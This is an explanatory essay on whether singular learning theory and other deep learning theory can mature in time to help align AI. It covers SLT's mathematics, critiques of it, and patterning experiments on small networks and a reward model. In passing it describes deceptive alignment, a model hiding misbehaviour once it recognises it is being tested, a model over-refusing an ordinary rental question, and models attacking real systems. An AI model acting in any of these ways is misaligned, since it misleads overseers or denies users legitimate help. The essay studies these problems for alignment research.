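# Will deep learning theory, such as singular learning theory, mature in time to help align AI?

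## Why some researchers want a theory and others will not wait for one

Deep learning theory is the mathematical study of what neural networks learn, how they learn it and how they behave on new inputs. Some AI safety researchers hold that nobody can align very capable AI systems with confidence until such a theory exists. Some of them work on singular learning theory (SLT), a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades. Other researchers expect the theory to come too late, or see no need for it, and would rather run experiments on today's models. Time matters to both camps because some forecasters now expect AI to exceed human ability in only a few years.

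### Loss, generalisation and alignment

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. In a language model, the function takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next word. Training starts from random weights. A program runs the network on examples, computes the loss, which measures how badly the network predicted them, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and after enough repetitions the loss is low.

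A low loss means that a network fits its training data well. Generalisation is how the trained network behaves on inputs that were not in that data. Users of a deployed system depend on generalisation nearly all the time, since few of their requests exactly match a training example.

Alignment means making an AI system try to do what its developers or users intend, including in situations its training did not cover. That last condition makes alignment largely a question of generalisation. Prosaic alignment is the attempt to align systems built with today's methods, mainly by experimenting on current models. A standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred.

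### The argument from data to behaviour

The position paper *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) makes a full case for theory. Two of its eight authors, Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, founded Timaeus, a nonprofit that bases its alignment research on singular learning theory (*Embryology of AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution).

Developers choose the data that training turns into an AI system's weights, rather than writing its goals into code. Hoogland (2025), in the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, pairs alignment techniques with techniques for raising capability that use the same procedure on different data. Next-word prediction on internet text produces a general language model, and the same procedure on examples of helpful conduct is safety fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning against an automatic checker of mathematical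 answers produces a reasoning model, and against human preferences it is RLHF.

The data in turn shape what forms inside the network. Interpretability researchers, who study the internals of trained networks, have found circuits, parts of a network that together carry out a recognisable step of computation. As evidence for the link to data, Hoogland notes that the same network design produces completely different models when trained on different data, and that different designs trained on the same data often end up with very similar internal representations.

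However, many settings of a network's weights reach the same loss on the training data, and some of them produce their answers in different ways. Suppose a developer trains two assistants on questions whose answers reviewers can check, and one learns to give true answers while the other learns to give whatever a reviewer would accept. The two behave identically on those questions and differ only on questions that no reviewer can check. Hoogland's extreme example is deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to be aligned throughout training and misbehaves once people rely on it.

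Like training, a safety test covers only a sample of situations. It removes the models that fail and keeps all those that pass, whatever their reasons for passing. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that testing alone cannot give assurance about a general system in wide use. Developers would need to know how training data shape a model's internal structure and how that structure determines its behaviour.

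The paper also gives a reason to expect trouble even when the data specify the intended behaviour perfectly. In the idealised Bayesian learning that SLT describes, a simple, slightly inaccurate solution can be more probable than a complex, accurate one as long as data are limited. Human values are full of exceptions and edge cases, and a shortcut that satisfies most of them may be far simpler. Training could therefore settle on the shortcut even where the intended behaviour has the lowest loss. Real-world data also contain patterns that nobody wants a system to adopt, such as that gathering resources helps with almost any goal and that people often make bad decisions. A very capable system that had learned the second pattern might sideline people while leaving them formally in charge.

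The premises are well supported, though the paper acknowledges one complication. In reinforcement learning, which plays a much larger part in training than it used to, the model's own actions help produce the data, so developers control the data less directly. The final step of the argument is weaker. If testing is not enough, developers must supplement it, but not necessarily with a theory. They might inspect a model's internals with rough tools, limit what the model can do, or monitor it in use.

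### Evidence from models weaker than people

Geoffrey Irving, who has trained models at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has a similar worry. He was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute and is now cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, a new research organisation that works on aligning superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability). In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that all present evidence of good behaviour comes from models that people can still supervise, and that somewhere past human level, supervisors will no longer understand what they are rewarding.

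Irving's example is Sparrow, a DeepMind model from about 2022. The team had trained it mostly to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. After they trained it on some poetry, it still answered questions acceptably but readily wrote vile poems about racism, so its restraint was limited to one kind of task. Irving's second example is from the board game Go. A program that trains for long enough against one weak opponent learns tricks that beat that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong one. A human supervisor is like the weak opponent once the model has surpassed them.

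Sparrow was a weak model by current standards, and Irving accepts that more capable models may generalise as intended more reliably. But he objects to relying on this as heavily as the labs do, and mentions that Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, recently refused an ordinary question about his rental contract as if it were a cyberattack. That refusal is weak evidence, but he also cites better evidence from experiments on how the effects of narrow training spread. When researchers trained models to write insecure code without disclosing it, the models also began to praise dictators, and a more recent OpenAI paper found that good behaviour spreads in the same way. Irving complains that nobody has a good account, even in a toy model, of how these links between distant areas of behaviour form and survive further training.

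Irving sees several ways to learn about systems that do not exist yet. Labs study the most advanced models they have, and researchers can also design a small experiment around an obstacle they expect to appear later, or reason about a mathematical model of a superintelligent system. One such obstacle complicates the case for theory, because an experiment found it before theorists did. In debate, a proposed method of supervision, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a human judges. When Beth Barnes ran debates between people at OpenAI, dishonest debaters could win with arguments so tangled that neither side could locate the flaw. Theorists could easily describe the problem mathematically afterwards, and Irving says it threatens every method in which AI systems help to supervise stronger ones.

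### The case for experiment

Almost everything that works in machine learning was found by trial and error. Engineers enlarged networks, changed the data and kept what helped, with very little theory of why it helped. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this. Irving says the labs are indifferent to theory because experiments have worked for decades, first for capabilities and then, to some degree, for everyday safety.

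Neel Nanda and seven colleagues based a research policy on that experience in December 2025. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, they reported that their team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, partly because progress had disappointed them. They now pick a problem that matters for the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level across most intellectual work), look for a task on current models that tracks progress on the problem, and try the simplest method first. Projects that start with open-ended exploration must find such a task within a set time, ideally two weeks, or stop.

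The team adopted this policy after a mistake. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's internal activity into many components, each of which researchers hope will represent a recognisable concept. The team improved the tools' technical scores without finding out what the tools were useful for. When researchers tried them on practical tasks, the results were often poor. For instance, the team had expected classifiers built from these components to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Theorists who work without a practical task can lose years in the same way.

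Their leading example of success comes from Anthropic, where the rate of misaligned behaviour on the usual alignment tests dropped to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tests had stopped working because the model had become better at recognising them and behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to compute a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to awareness of being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders, after years of investment, did no better than this simple method.

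The episode supports the premise that testing is not enough, since a perfect score hid a real problem. It is also evidence against the claim that only a theory can help, because Lindsey's team understood the model very incompletely and their repair still recovered much of what the test had missed.

Empiricists also distrust the systems that theorists study. The Google DeepMind team hold work on toy models and tiny language models to a higher standard, because findings there may be quirks that do not carry over to the most advanced models. SLT's theorems also mostly concern Bayesian learning, which considers every possible setting of a network's weights at once. No computer could do this for a large network. SGD instead takes small local steps and can get stuck behind barriers, as *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* points out. Hoogland concedes this gap and treats the Bayesian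 account as an idealisation whose predictions researchers must check on real networks.

Nanda and his colleagues also want their work to be useful within about ten years, and they think AGI within two to five years is likely enough to favour research that would help in that time. They would keep this approach even if AGI were 20 years away, because they think research advances faster with frequent feedback. Basic science without clear milestones feels to them like "fumbling in the dark".

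Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that the team, once devoted to fully explaining neural networks, now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Recent models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, so people who read the written reasoning catch fewer problems. There have also been real cases of models misbehaving, in some cases by attacking real computer systems, and a theory that arrives in five years would be too late to help investigate them.

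Neither team dismisses theory. Nanda and his colleagues call complete reverse-engineering one bet among several, and say they would welcome a complicated method from SLT if it verifiably worked. Lindsey says one of the needs interpretability should meet is anticipating how training will shape a model's alignment, which is very nearly the question *You Are What You Eat* addresses. The disagreement is about what the next researcher should work on, and how long a line of work may continue before it must show a practical result.

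### The theorists' replies

Murfet responds to the demand for practical results by arguing that experiments support broader conclusions when they test a general theory. An isolated experiment supports few conclusions beyond the network studied, but one that confirms a general theory also supports its other predictions, including those about networks nobody has examined. On this view, the early experiments at Timaeus were meant to test SLT, and critics misunderstand that purpose when they ask what each one discovered by itself.

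That is a fair account of why theories are worth having, but it holds only where the theory's assumptions hold, and it is uncertain whether SLT's assumptions fit the training of large models. A theory might also predict the behaviour of small networks correctly for years without helping anyone decide whether to release a large one.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer the objection that alignment needs no theory by pointing to the history of engineering. Tinkerers built the early steam engines, but as pressures and temperatures rose, engines exploded, and safety came to depend on thermodynamics. They add that nuclear reactors could not run safely at all without deep theory. Hoogland gives the example of a boiler explosion that killed ten people on a steam packet at Norwich in 1817. A parliamentary committee then recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests, and the deeper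 theory followed some two to five decades later.

The comparison makes it plausible that theory matters eventually, but its timing supports the researchers who will not wait. Valves and pressure tests came before thermodynamics, which arrived decades too late to help the passengers at Norwich. Engineers could also study a burst boiler and build a better one, whereas there might be no second attempt if a superintelligent system escaped human control. Some theorists are therefore unwilling to rely on learning from accidents, but for the same reason a theory that came too late would be worthless.

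The position paper answers the charge that networks are too complicated to understand by pointing to sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool that had found rich, readable structure in large language models. It suggests that larger models might even be easier to interpret, and notes that the interior of the stars once seemed beyond the reach of science. It also admits that the degree of understanding safety requires may well be out of reach. Later in 2025 the Google DeepMind team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, though it still rates them highly for finding things that researchers were not looking for. Networks do contain structure that researchers can find, but it remains open whether finding it gives developers enough control.

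### What "in time" means, and what has to be ready

Theory has to mature before the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Forecasters mostly use other terms. Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive in two to three years, in 2028 or 2029, though he grants that it could take ten and hopes for ten or twenty. He expects models to improve quickly at tasks where success is hard to check, such as planning and judgement, because they are getting good at producing the training data those tasks require. Transformative AI could come before his dates, since it doesn't have to be as capable as superintelligence. In a 2026 roadmap, Anthropic says "powerful AI" may appear in the next one to two years.

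These are judgements by people close to the work, and Irving himself regrets the lack of good data on progress at tasks that are hard to check. The shorter estimates leave until around 2029, and the longer ones until the late 2030s or the 2040s. Theory would have to be ready sooner than that, because labs need time to test a result and build it into training. The methods that work may also be slower and more expensive than the ones that don't, and Irving thinks labs in an all-out race would struggle to adopt them without some pressure from governments.

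How much theory has to be ready depends on what people want from it, and there are three levels of success. The lowest is a useful tool, meaning a measurement or method derived from theory that does better than simple alternatives on a real safety task. In AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024), Hoogland hoped for tools that would show when a test predicts behaviour in deployment, or detect a model that is planning to turn on its users. The Google DeepMind team's standard fits this level well, because it requires the tool to work but doesn't require anyone to accept the whole theory behind it.

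A partial science that guides training would go further. Developers could predict, within known limits, how a change in the data would affect a model's behaviour. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues propose using such a science for "patterning", which means choosing data to produce a desired structure in a network. Irving's hopes for Resolution are similar in scope. Theorists would show in a simplified setting that one training method runs into an obstacle that another avoids, and labs would then try the better method at full scale.

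The most demanding grade is a guarantee, meaning a proof or a comparably strong argument that a particular system will keep doing what people intend in situations beyond its training, including ones that people can no longer judge. Irving says nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that methods in which AI systems help supervise stronger ones would keep working.

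## What has been proved about how neural networks learn

Watanabe proved the main theorems of SLT for a broad class of statistical models that includes many neural networks. The critics accept the mathematics but question how much of it applies to networks trained by gradient descent on limited data.

### Why neural networks are singular

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of its parameters. Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models, in which any change to the parameters changes the distribution. A straight line fitted to data is an example, since a different slope or height always gives a different line. In a singular model, some changes to the parameters leave the distribution unchanged.

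Many neural networks use neurons that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all the weights leading into such a neuron and halving all the weights leading out does not change the function the network computes. This symmetry alone makes the network singular, but every such network has it throughout training, so it does little to distinguish one solution from another.

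A neural network's weights can sometimes change without affecting its output. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet explains that the interesting cases are those that differ between solutions. For example, if a network has learned to ignore a neuron by setting all its outgoing weights to zero, the neuron's incoming weights can take any value. A solution that ignores many neurons has far more of this freedom than one that uses them all.

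### The local learning coefficient

SLT measures a trained solution's slack by the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the solution's own loss. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where the exponent λ is called the local learning coefficient (LLC). When the LLC is high, the volume shrinks quickly, so the solution needs its weights set precisely.

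With one parameter w and a loss of w², the settings within a tolerance of ε lie between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, they lie between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. The w⁴ loss is flatter near its minimum, so at a tolerance of 0.0001 its range of settings is 0.2 wide, compared with 0.02 for w².

A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2. Murfet gives an example of a singular model with ten parameters whose loss is a sum of only eight squares. The other two parameters have no effect, so λ is 4 instead of 5. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) also describe λ as the number of bits needed to get twice as close to the best possible loss. If λ is 20, halving the allowed distance from the best loss divides the volume of parameters within that distance by 2²⁰, or about a million.

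### The free energy formula

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which gives every parameter setting a probability before any data arrive. Each training example then raises the probability of the settings that predicted it well and lowers that of the others. The result is the posterior. To compare two solutions, statisticians add up the posterior probability in the neighbourhood of each. The free energy F of a neighbourhood is minus the logarithm of that probability, leaving out a constant that is the same for all neighbourhoods, so a lower free energy means a more probable solution. Watanabe proved that when the number of examples n is large,

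F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the loss of the solution and λ is its LLC. The approximation drops terms that grow more slowly than log n.

A rough argument shows where the second term comes from. After n examples, a setting whose loss is higher than the best by ε is less probable than the best setting by a factor of about e^(nε), so only settings within about 1/n of the best loss still matter. By the definition of the LLC, their volume is about (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of that volume is the second term, λ log n.

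Suppose a simple solution has λ = 20 and a complex one has λ = 50, but the simple solution's loss is 0.01 higher. The simple solution's free energy then includes an extra 0.01n for its inaccuracy, and the complex solution's includes an extra 30 log n for its complexity. The balance changes with n as follows, using natural logarithms.

| Examples (n) | Extra for inaccuracy (simple solution) | Extra for complexity (complex solution) | More probable solution |
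|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 207 | simple |
| 10,000 | 100 | 276 | simple |
| 31,000 | 310 | 310 | about even |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 345 | complex |

The change is abrupt. At 30,000 examples the simple solution is still about 10,000 times as probable as the complex one, but by 32,000 the complex one is several thousand times as probable as the simple one. SLT researchers call such a change a phase transition. In a regular model, the posterior instead narrows gradually around one best setting.

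Suppose the complex solution is the intended behaviour and the simple one is a misaligned shortcut, as *You Are What You Eat* warns can happen. With fewer than about 31,000 examples, an ideal Bayesian learner would almost certainly end up with the shortcut.

More data solves the problem in this example only because the shortcut makes mistakes that show up in the data. If those mistakes were rare enough for the gap in loss to be 0.0001, it would take about 4.6 million examples for the intended solution to become more probable than the shortcut. If both solutions fitted the data equally well, the odds in favour of the shortcut would keep rising as data accumulated. The odds would instead favour the intended solution if it had the lower LLC.

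### Whether the theorem explains generalisation

Modern networks are overparameterised: they have enough parameters to fit their training data in many different ways, most of which would fail on new inputs. Classical learning theorists tried to explain why networks generalise anyway by limiting the complexity of the functions they could learn. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (LawrenceC, 2026) describes how that approach failed. In 2016 Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary networks on standard image datasets with random labels. The networks memorised the labels, and one reached 95.2% training accuracy on ImageNet, a large image dataset. Networks of the same kind generalise well when the labels are correct, so a limit on complexity that ignores the data can't explain the difference.

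*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that other long-standing frameworks already account for this behaviour.

Singular learning theory (SLT) appears to offer its own explanation of generalisation, which is that Bayesian learning favours solutions with a low local learning coefficient (LLC), that these solutions are simple, and that simple solutions generalise. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse rejects the assumption that a low LLC means a simple function.

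Skalse's counterexample is a model with 15 parameters that represents polynomials up to x⁴. Its constant term is one parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to the coefficient of x⁴, which is a product of five. The training data are a single point, y = 1 at x = 1, which both the constant function y = 1 and y = x⁴ fit. Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lower LLC, because there are more ways to vary the parameters around it without changing the function. A Bayesian learner would then lean towards x⁴, even though most people would call the constant simpler.

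An LLC depends on how a model encodes functions in its parameters. SLT's theorems hold for almost any encoding, so they cannot explain what is special about the encoding in neural networks. Skalse's own explanation of generalisation is that in neural networks simple functions correspond to exponentially more parameter settings than complicated ones, and that gradient descent behaves roughly like a random draw from the settings that fit the data. Skalse thinks low-LLC solutions in neural networks are probably simple, but that this has to be shown separately. Once it has been, Skalse argues, SLT is no longer needed to explain generalisation.

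Murfet replied that he was not sure the LLCs in the example are what Skalse claims, though he agreed that someone could build a model with that property. He accepted most of the wider criticism. He thinks SLT comes close to explaining how an overparameterised model can generalise at all, but doesn't explain why neural networks generalise on real data. Researchers do not yet understand what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models, or what makes a dataset "natural". Murfet also acknowledged that some people believed SLT had solved this problem, and said he saw its value in studying phase transitions and how structure forms.

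This matters for alignment because nobody can tell from a verbal description whether a misaligned shortcut has a low LLC. Encoding "do whatever the reviewer would accept" in a network might require more precise weights than encoding a full account of human values, even though it sounds simpler. Researchers would have to estimate the LLC in the network itself.

### Limited data and inexact singularities

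Watanabe's formula becomes exact as the number of examples goes to infinity while the number of parameters stays fixed. Large language models have billions of parameters, and Dmitry Vaintrob warns in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that the formula's error could therefore be enormous at realistic amounts of data. In the worst case, the amount of data needed to guarantee that the formula is accurate grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters. Vaintrob concedes that approximations in the sciences often work long before their guarantees apply, but thinks nobody should assume that this one does.

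The theorem also requires flat directions to be exactly flat. If the loss is again w⁴ but with a tiny imperfection added, such as 0.000001w², then λ is strictly 1/2, as in a regular model. This is true however small the imperfection is, because it is still larger than w⁴ very close to zero. Trained networks usually only approximate the tidy solutions that theorists write down, so Vaintrob expects nearly all the interesting singularities to disappear in the strict limit, leaving little besides symmetries such as doubling and halving.

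In this small example, the imperfection is harmless in practice. It dominates only when the tolerance falls to around 10⁻¹², which corresponds to about a trillion examples. With less data, the loss behaves like w⁴. *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) makes a similar point about training. Gradient descent uses small random batches of data, so its steps are noisy, and it cannot distinguish a flat region from a nearly flat one where the loss varies by less than the noise.

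That answer works only if there is a clear gap between effects that are negligible and effects that matter, and Vaintrob describes a case without one. In LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, engineers adjust a large weight matrix using the product of two smaller matrices. If the product has to approximate a typical weight matrix, the components it must reproduce weaken gradually and never reach zero. SLT's formula needs some of them to be exactly zero and the rest to be clearly larger. Vaintrob reports that treating the weak components as zero gives a prediction that grows with n at the wrong rate. However, he only sketches the calculation, and a matrix product is much simpler than a language model.

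In the comments on LawrenceC's April 2026 post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a defender of SLT answered the general objection by saying that physicists use approximations of this type all the time and that only experiments can show where they are valid. Murfet has said that the formula worked surprisingly well in small networks with little data. Another commenter guessed that networks usually learn to generalise with too little data for the formula's main terms to dominate. If so, the formula would be accurate only after the most important part of learning was over. Whether it is accurate for large models is still an open question.

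Vaintrob nevertheless admires Timaeus's experiments. He thinks their measurements are meaningful because of general links between statistical physics and learning, which hold whether or not the network is near a singularity. A successful experiment may therefore not be evidence for Watanabe's formula in particular, which complicates Murfet's defence of the experiments as tests of SLT.

### From Bayesian inference to gradient descent

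In the worked example, a Bayesian learner drops the shortcut at about 31,000 examples. But gradient descent can get stuck on the shortcut and never reach the better solution, no matter how much data there is.

Murfet said on AXRP that there is no rigorous justification for inferring how a network changes with more training from how the posterior changes with more samples. Wang and Murfet assume that gradient descent finds solutions that the posterior favours, and they write that this "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem". They cite some theoretical and experimental support, and they also count their own results as evidence. They used the posterior to work out changes to the training data, and those changes had the predicted effects on small networks trained by gradient descent.

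Theorists start with the Bayesian case because it is much easier. The posterior probability of a parameter setting depends only on the prior, the model and the data, whereas the probability that gradient descent ends at that setting depends on every path it could take from every starting point. Nobody has found an equivalent of the free energy formula for gradient descent. Skalse is not worried by this gap because he thinks gradient descent is close enough to Bayesian sampling in practice.

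*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2026) partly connects training to the Bayesian posterior. It models the late stage of training as diffusion through a porous material, where particles move easily through some regions and slowly through others. In this model, with reasonable training settings, the long-run distribution of the weights within a region is a modified posterior that weights the data differently and accounts for how accessible different parts of the region are.

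This result supports the hypothesis, but it covers only plain stochastic gradient descent, whereas developers usually train language models with more elaborate methods such as Adam. It also assumes that training settles into a steady distribution. Most importantly for alignment, it describes behaviour within a region, not which region training enters, and the aligned and misaligned solutions may well be in different regions.

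### What academic theory has delivered

Academic deep learning theorists mostly use other mathematics. Their clearest practical success concerns the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Engineers usually find a good learning rate by trial and error, which is too expensive on the largest models. They would like to find it on a small model and reuse it on a large one, but in an ordinary network the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider (has more neurons in each layer).

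Theorists made progress by studying infinitely wide networks, in which averages over neurons replace the details of each one. How such a network learns depends on how the starting weights and the learning rate change as the width grows. In one type of limit, the network's internal features stay at their random starting values, which describes real networks poorly. In the other, the features develop during training. Greg Yang and colleagues proved that every workable choice of scaling leads to one of these two limits, and worked out how to obtain the second. Under their recipe, the maximal update parameterisation or μP, the best learning rate stays nearly constant as the width increases, so engineers can find it on a small network and use it on a large one.

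*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) uses μP as evidence that theory is becoming useful, but acknowledges that the mathematics doesn't fully account for how well the method works at practical widths. In *Quick Paper Review*, LawrenceC counters that people can derive such recipes from toy models or experiments, and reports that engineers told him academic theory had not been useful for large language models. A few days later, after reading about the earlier research behind μP, he decided he had been too harsh, because at least one line of theory had built on itself for years and made correct predictions. He agrees that μP itself does little for safety. It makes training predictable but doesn't show what the network learns.

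Simon and colleagues call current understanding of deep learning "primitive" and admit that theory has little role in everyday practice. They are still optimistic, partly because networks are easy to study, since researchers can record every weight and rerun any experiment. They also note that the field has attracted many more scientists and that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. They list ten open problems that they expect theorists to solve "in the next decade", or by about 2036, which is several years after Irving's most likely date for superintelligence.

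Two of the ten problems are close to the questions about SLT. One is whether training favours functions that are simple in some precise sense, and the other is how to define a network's features mathematically. Simon and colleagues believe SLT researchers want the same kind of theory as they do but are using different tools.

Other academics think theorists often choose the wrong problems. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) examines popular puzzles such as grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. The paper finds little evidence that these puzzles occur in real applications, and recommends using them to test broad theories instead of inventing a separate explanation for each. Skalse suggested grokking as something SLT might explain well. By the paper's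 standard, explaining grokking would count in SLT's favour only if the same explanation also made correct predictions about ordinary training.

LawrenceC also argues that the theory Simon and colleagues propose is not ambitious enough. It would predict averages, such as the overall loss, but would not identify the algorithm that a particular network had learned, so nobody could use it to audit a model. Simon and colleagues accept much of this. They compare their theory to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology, and place their own work farthest from psychology.

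## What experiments on trained networks have shown

Researchers can now estimate SLT's quantities in networks with billions of parameters, and they have used some of these quantities to change what a network learns. The results are strongest in small networks trained on artificial tasks.

### Estimating the LLC by sampling

The LLC depends on the volume of parameter settings around a trained solution, which nobody can compute directly for a large network. Researchers sample instead. Starting from the trained weights, they run stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with random noise added at each step. The noise pushes the weights away from the solution, the gradient pulls them towards low loss, and an extra term pulls them back towards their trained values. The estimate of the LLC is

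λ ≈ nβ × (average loss of the sampled settings − loss of the trained network),

where n is the number of training examples and β sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss.

The one-parameter examples show why this works. If the loss is w², the sampled settings have an average loss of 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2, which is the exact value. If the loss is w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ) and the estimate is 1/4, which is also exact.

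### Susceptibilities and patterning

The same samples can also show how a network would respond to different training data. Suppose a researcher wants to lower a network's loss on some test questions. Among the sampled settings, those with a lower loss on one particular training example may also tend to have a lower loss on the test questions. Giving that example more weight would make those settings more probable and so lower the expected test loss. The size of this effect is the example's susceptibility,

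χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

where φ is the measured property (here the test loss), ℓ is the loss on the example, L is the average training loss, and the covariance is taken over the sampled settings. Nobody has to retrain the network to calculate it.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in context to check whether susceptibilities pick up real structure. They used Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. Tokens with similar susceptibilities formed 510 clusters that people could interpret, such as words that start sentences or opening brackets in mathematical functions. Half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in Pythia-70M, a model five times as large, and the clusters stayed coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Two very different methods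 therefore found much of the same structure, though this doesn't show that either is useful for safety.

Patterning runs the calculation backwards. For small changes, and leaving out a constant factor,

dμ = χ dh,

where dh lists the changes in the weights of the training examples, dμ lists the resulting changes in the measured properties, and χ is now a table of susceptibilities with a row for each property and a column for each example. To get a wanted change dμ, Wang and Murfet solve for the data:

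dh = χ⁺ dμ.

Training examples usually far outnumber properties, so many different reweightings would produce the desired change. The pseudo-inverse χ⁺ gives the smallest one. For example, if two training examples have susceptibilities of 3 and 4 and the researcher wants a change of 1, the smallest reweighting raises their weights by 0.12 and 0.16, because 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1.

### Steering small networks

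Wang and Murfet first tried this in January 2026 on a language model with 3 million parameters. Such models normally develop an induction circuit, which continues repeated phrases. If "the cat" appeared earlier in the text, the circuit predicts "cat" after the next "the". Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely tied to this circuit, then trained new models, weighting those tokens at zero, one, two or four times the normal amount.

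At zero weight, the circuit hardly formed. At four times the normal weight, it formed earlier and was stronger, often with three of the attention heads that do the copying instead of one or two. A model that never learns from repeated phrases is unlikely to develop a circuit for them, so the experiment is mainly a check that susceptibilities identify the right data. Calculating the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

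The second experiment is closer to the alignment problem. Small networks learned to judge whether strings of brackets were correctly formed. Two rules fitted all the training data, one requiring the brackets to be properly nested and the other requiring only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The rules disagree only on strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers but are not properly nested, and the training data contained none. A network's score on a test of such strings is close to 1 if it checks nesting and close to 0 if it only counts brackets.

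Wang and Murfet computed susceptibilities in networks that had learned each rule, looked for the kinds of string on which the susceptibilities differed most, and generated more strings of those kinds. They then trained 100 networks on each version of the data.

- **Original data:** the mean test score was 0.310, with most networks counting and some checking nesting.
- **More strings that would be properly nested without two extra closing brackets at the end:** the theory predicted that these would raise the LLC of the nesting rule and make it less likely to be learned. The LLC rose, and all 100 networks learned to count, with a mean score of 0.004.
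- **More strings with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets:** these were supposed to raise the LLC of the counting rule. The mean score rose to 0.497, as intended, but the LLCs of both rules fell, and that of the nesting rule fell much further.

The third result showed that the method worked, but it did not support the explanation behind it. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data may have been too large for a theory that assumes infinitesimal ones.

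The two rules agreed on the label of every added string, so Wang and Murfet steered the networks without showing them any example that distinguished the rules. A developer would need to do the same to get an assistant that gives true answers rather than whatever a reviewer would accept. But Wang and Murfet already had networks that followed each rule and a test to distinguish them, while a developer worried about deception may have neither.

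### Removing a bias from a reward model

In RLHF, a reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers and then scores answers in their place. Reward models tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers, partly because people choose the longer answer slightly more often than the shorter one. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used patterning to reduce this bias in a 9-billion-parameter reward model built on Google's Gemma 2. This was the first use of patterning on a practical problem.

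They measured the bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark in which a reward model must choose the better of two answers. On the easy split, the better answer is longer or more heavily formatted. On the hard split, the worse answer is, and on the normal split, the two answers match in style. The team computed susceptibilities for 74,508 training pairs, used them to choose weights for the pairs that were meant to raise the loss on the easy split and lower it on the hard split, and retrained the model with those weights. They also tried setting separate targets for five types of question. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

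| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| Patterned, three targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
| Patterned, fifteen targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 73.1 |

With three targets, the accuracy gap between the easy and hard splits shrank from 45 points to 17. Accuracy rose on the hard split but fell by about the same amount on the easy split, and it fell slightly on the normal split. The model became less biased but no better at recognising good answers. The team used RM-Bench to set the targets and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing its settings, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test.

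The three-target version also sharply reduced accuracy on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct response is to answer rather than refuse. On the easy split, accuracy on these questions fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

The team traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a full answer to a much shorter refusal. Patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27. More than a quarter of them had negative weights, which the team implemented by swapping the labels, so the model learned to prefer the refusal. Restoring the weights of all these pairs to 1 reduced the drop from 44 points to 13 without hurting the gain on the hard split. The fifteen-target version reduced the drop to under 2 points but did worse on RewardBench 2.

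Being able to trace a fault to particular training data is an advantage, but the team knew to look for this fault because RM-Bench happens to include such questions. Patterning produces the behavior developers specify, but it can also damage other behavior that they forget to measure.

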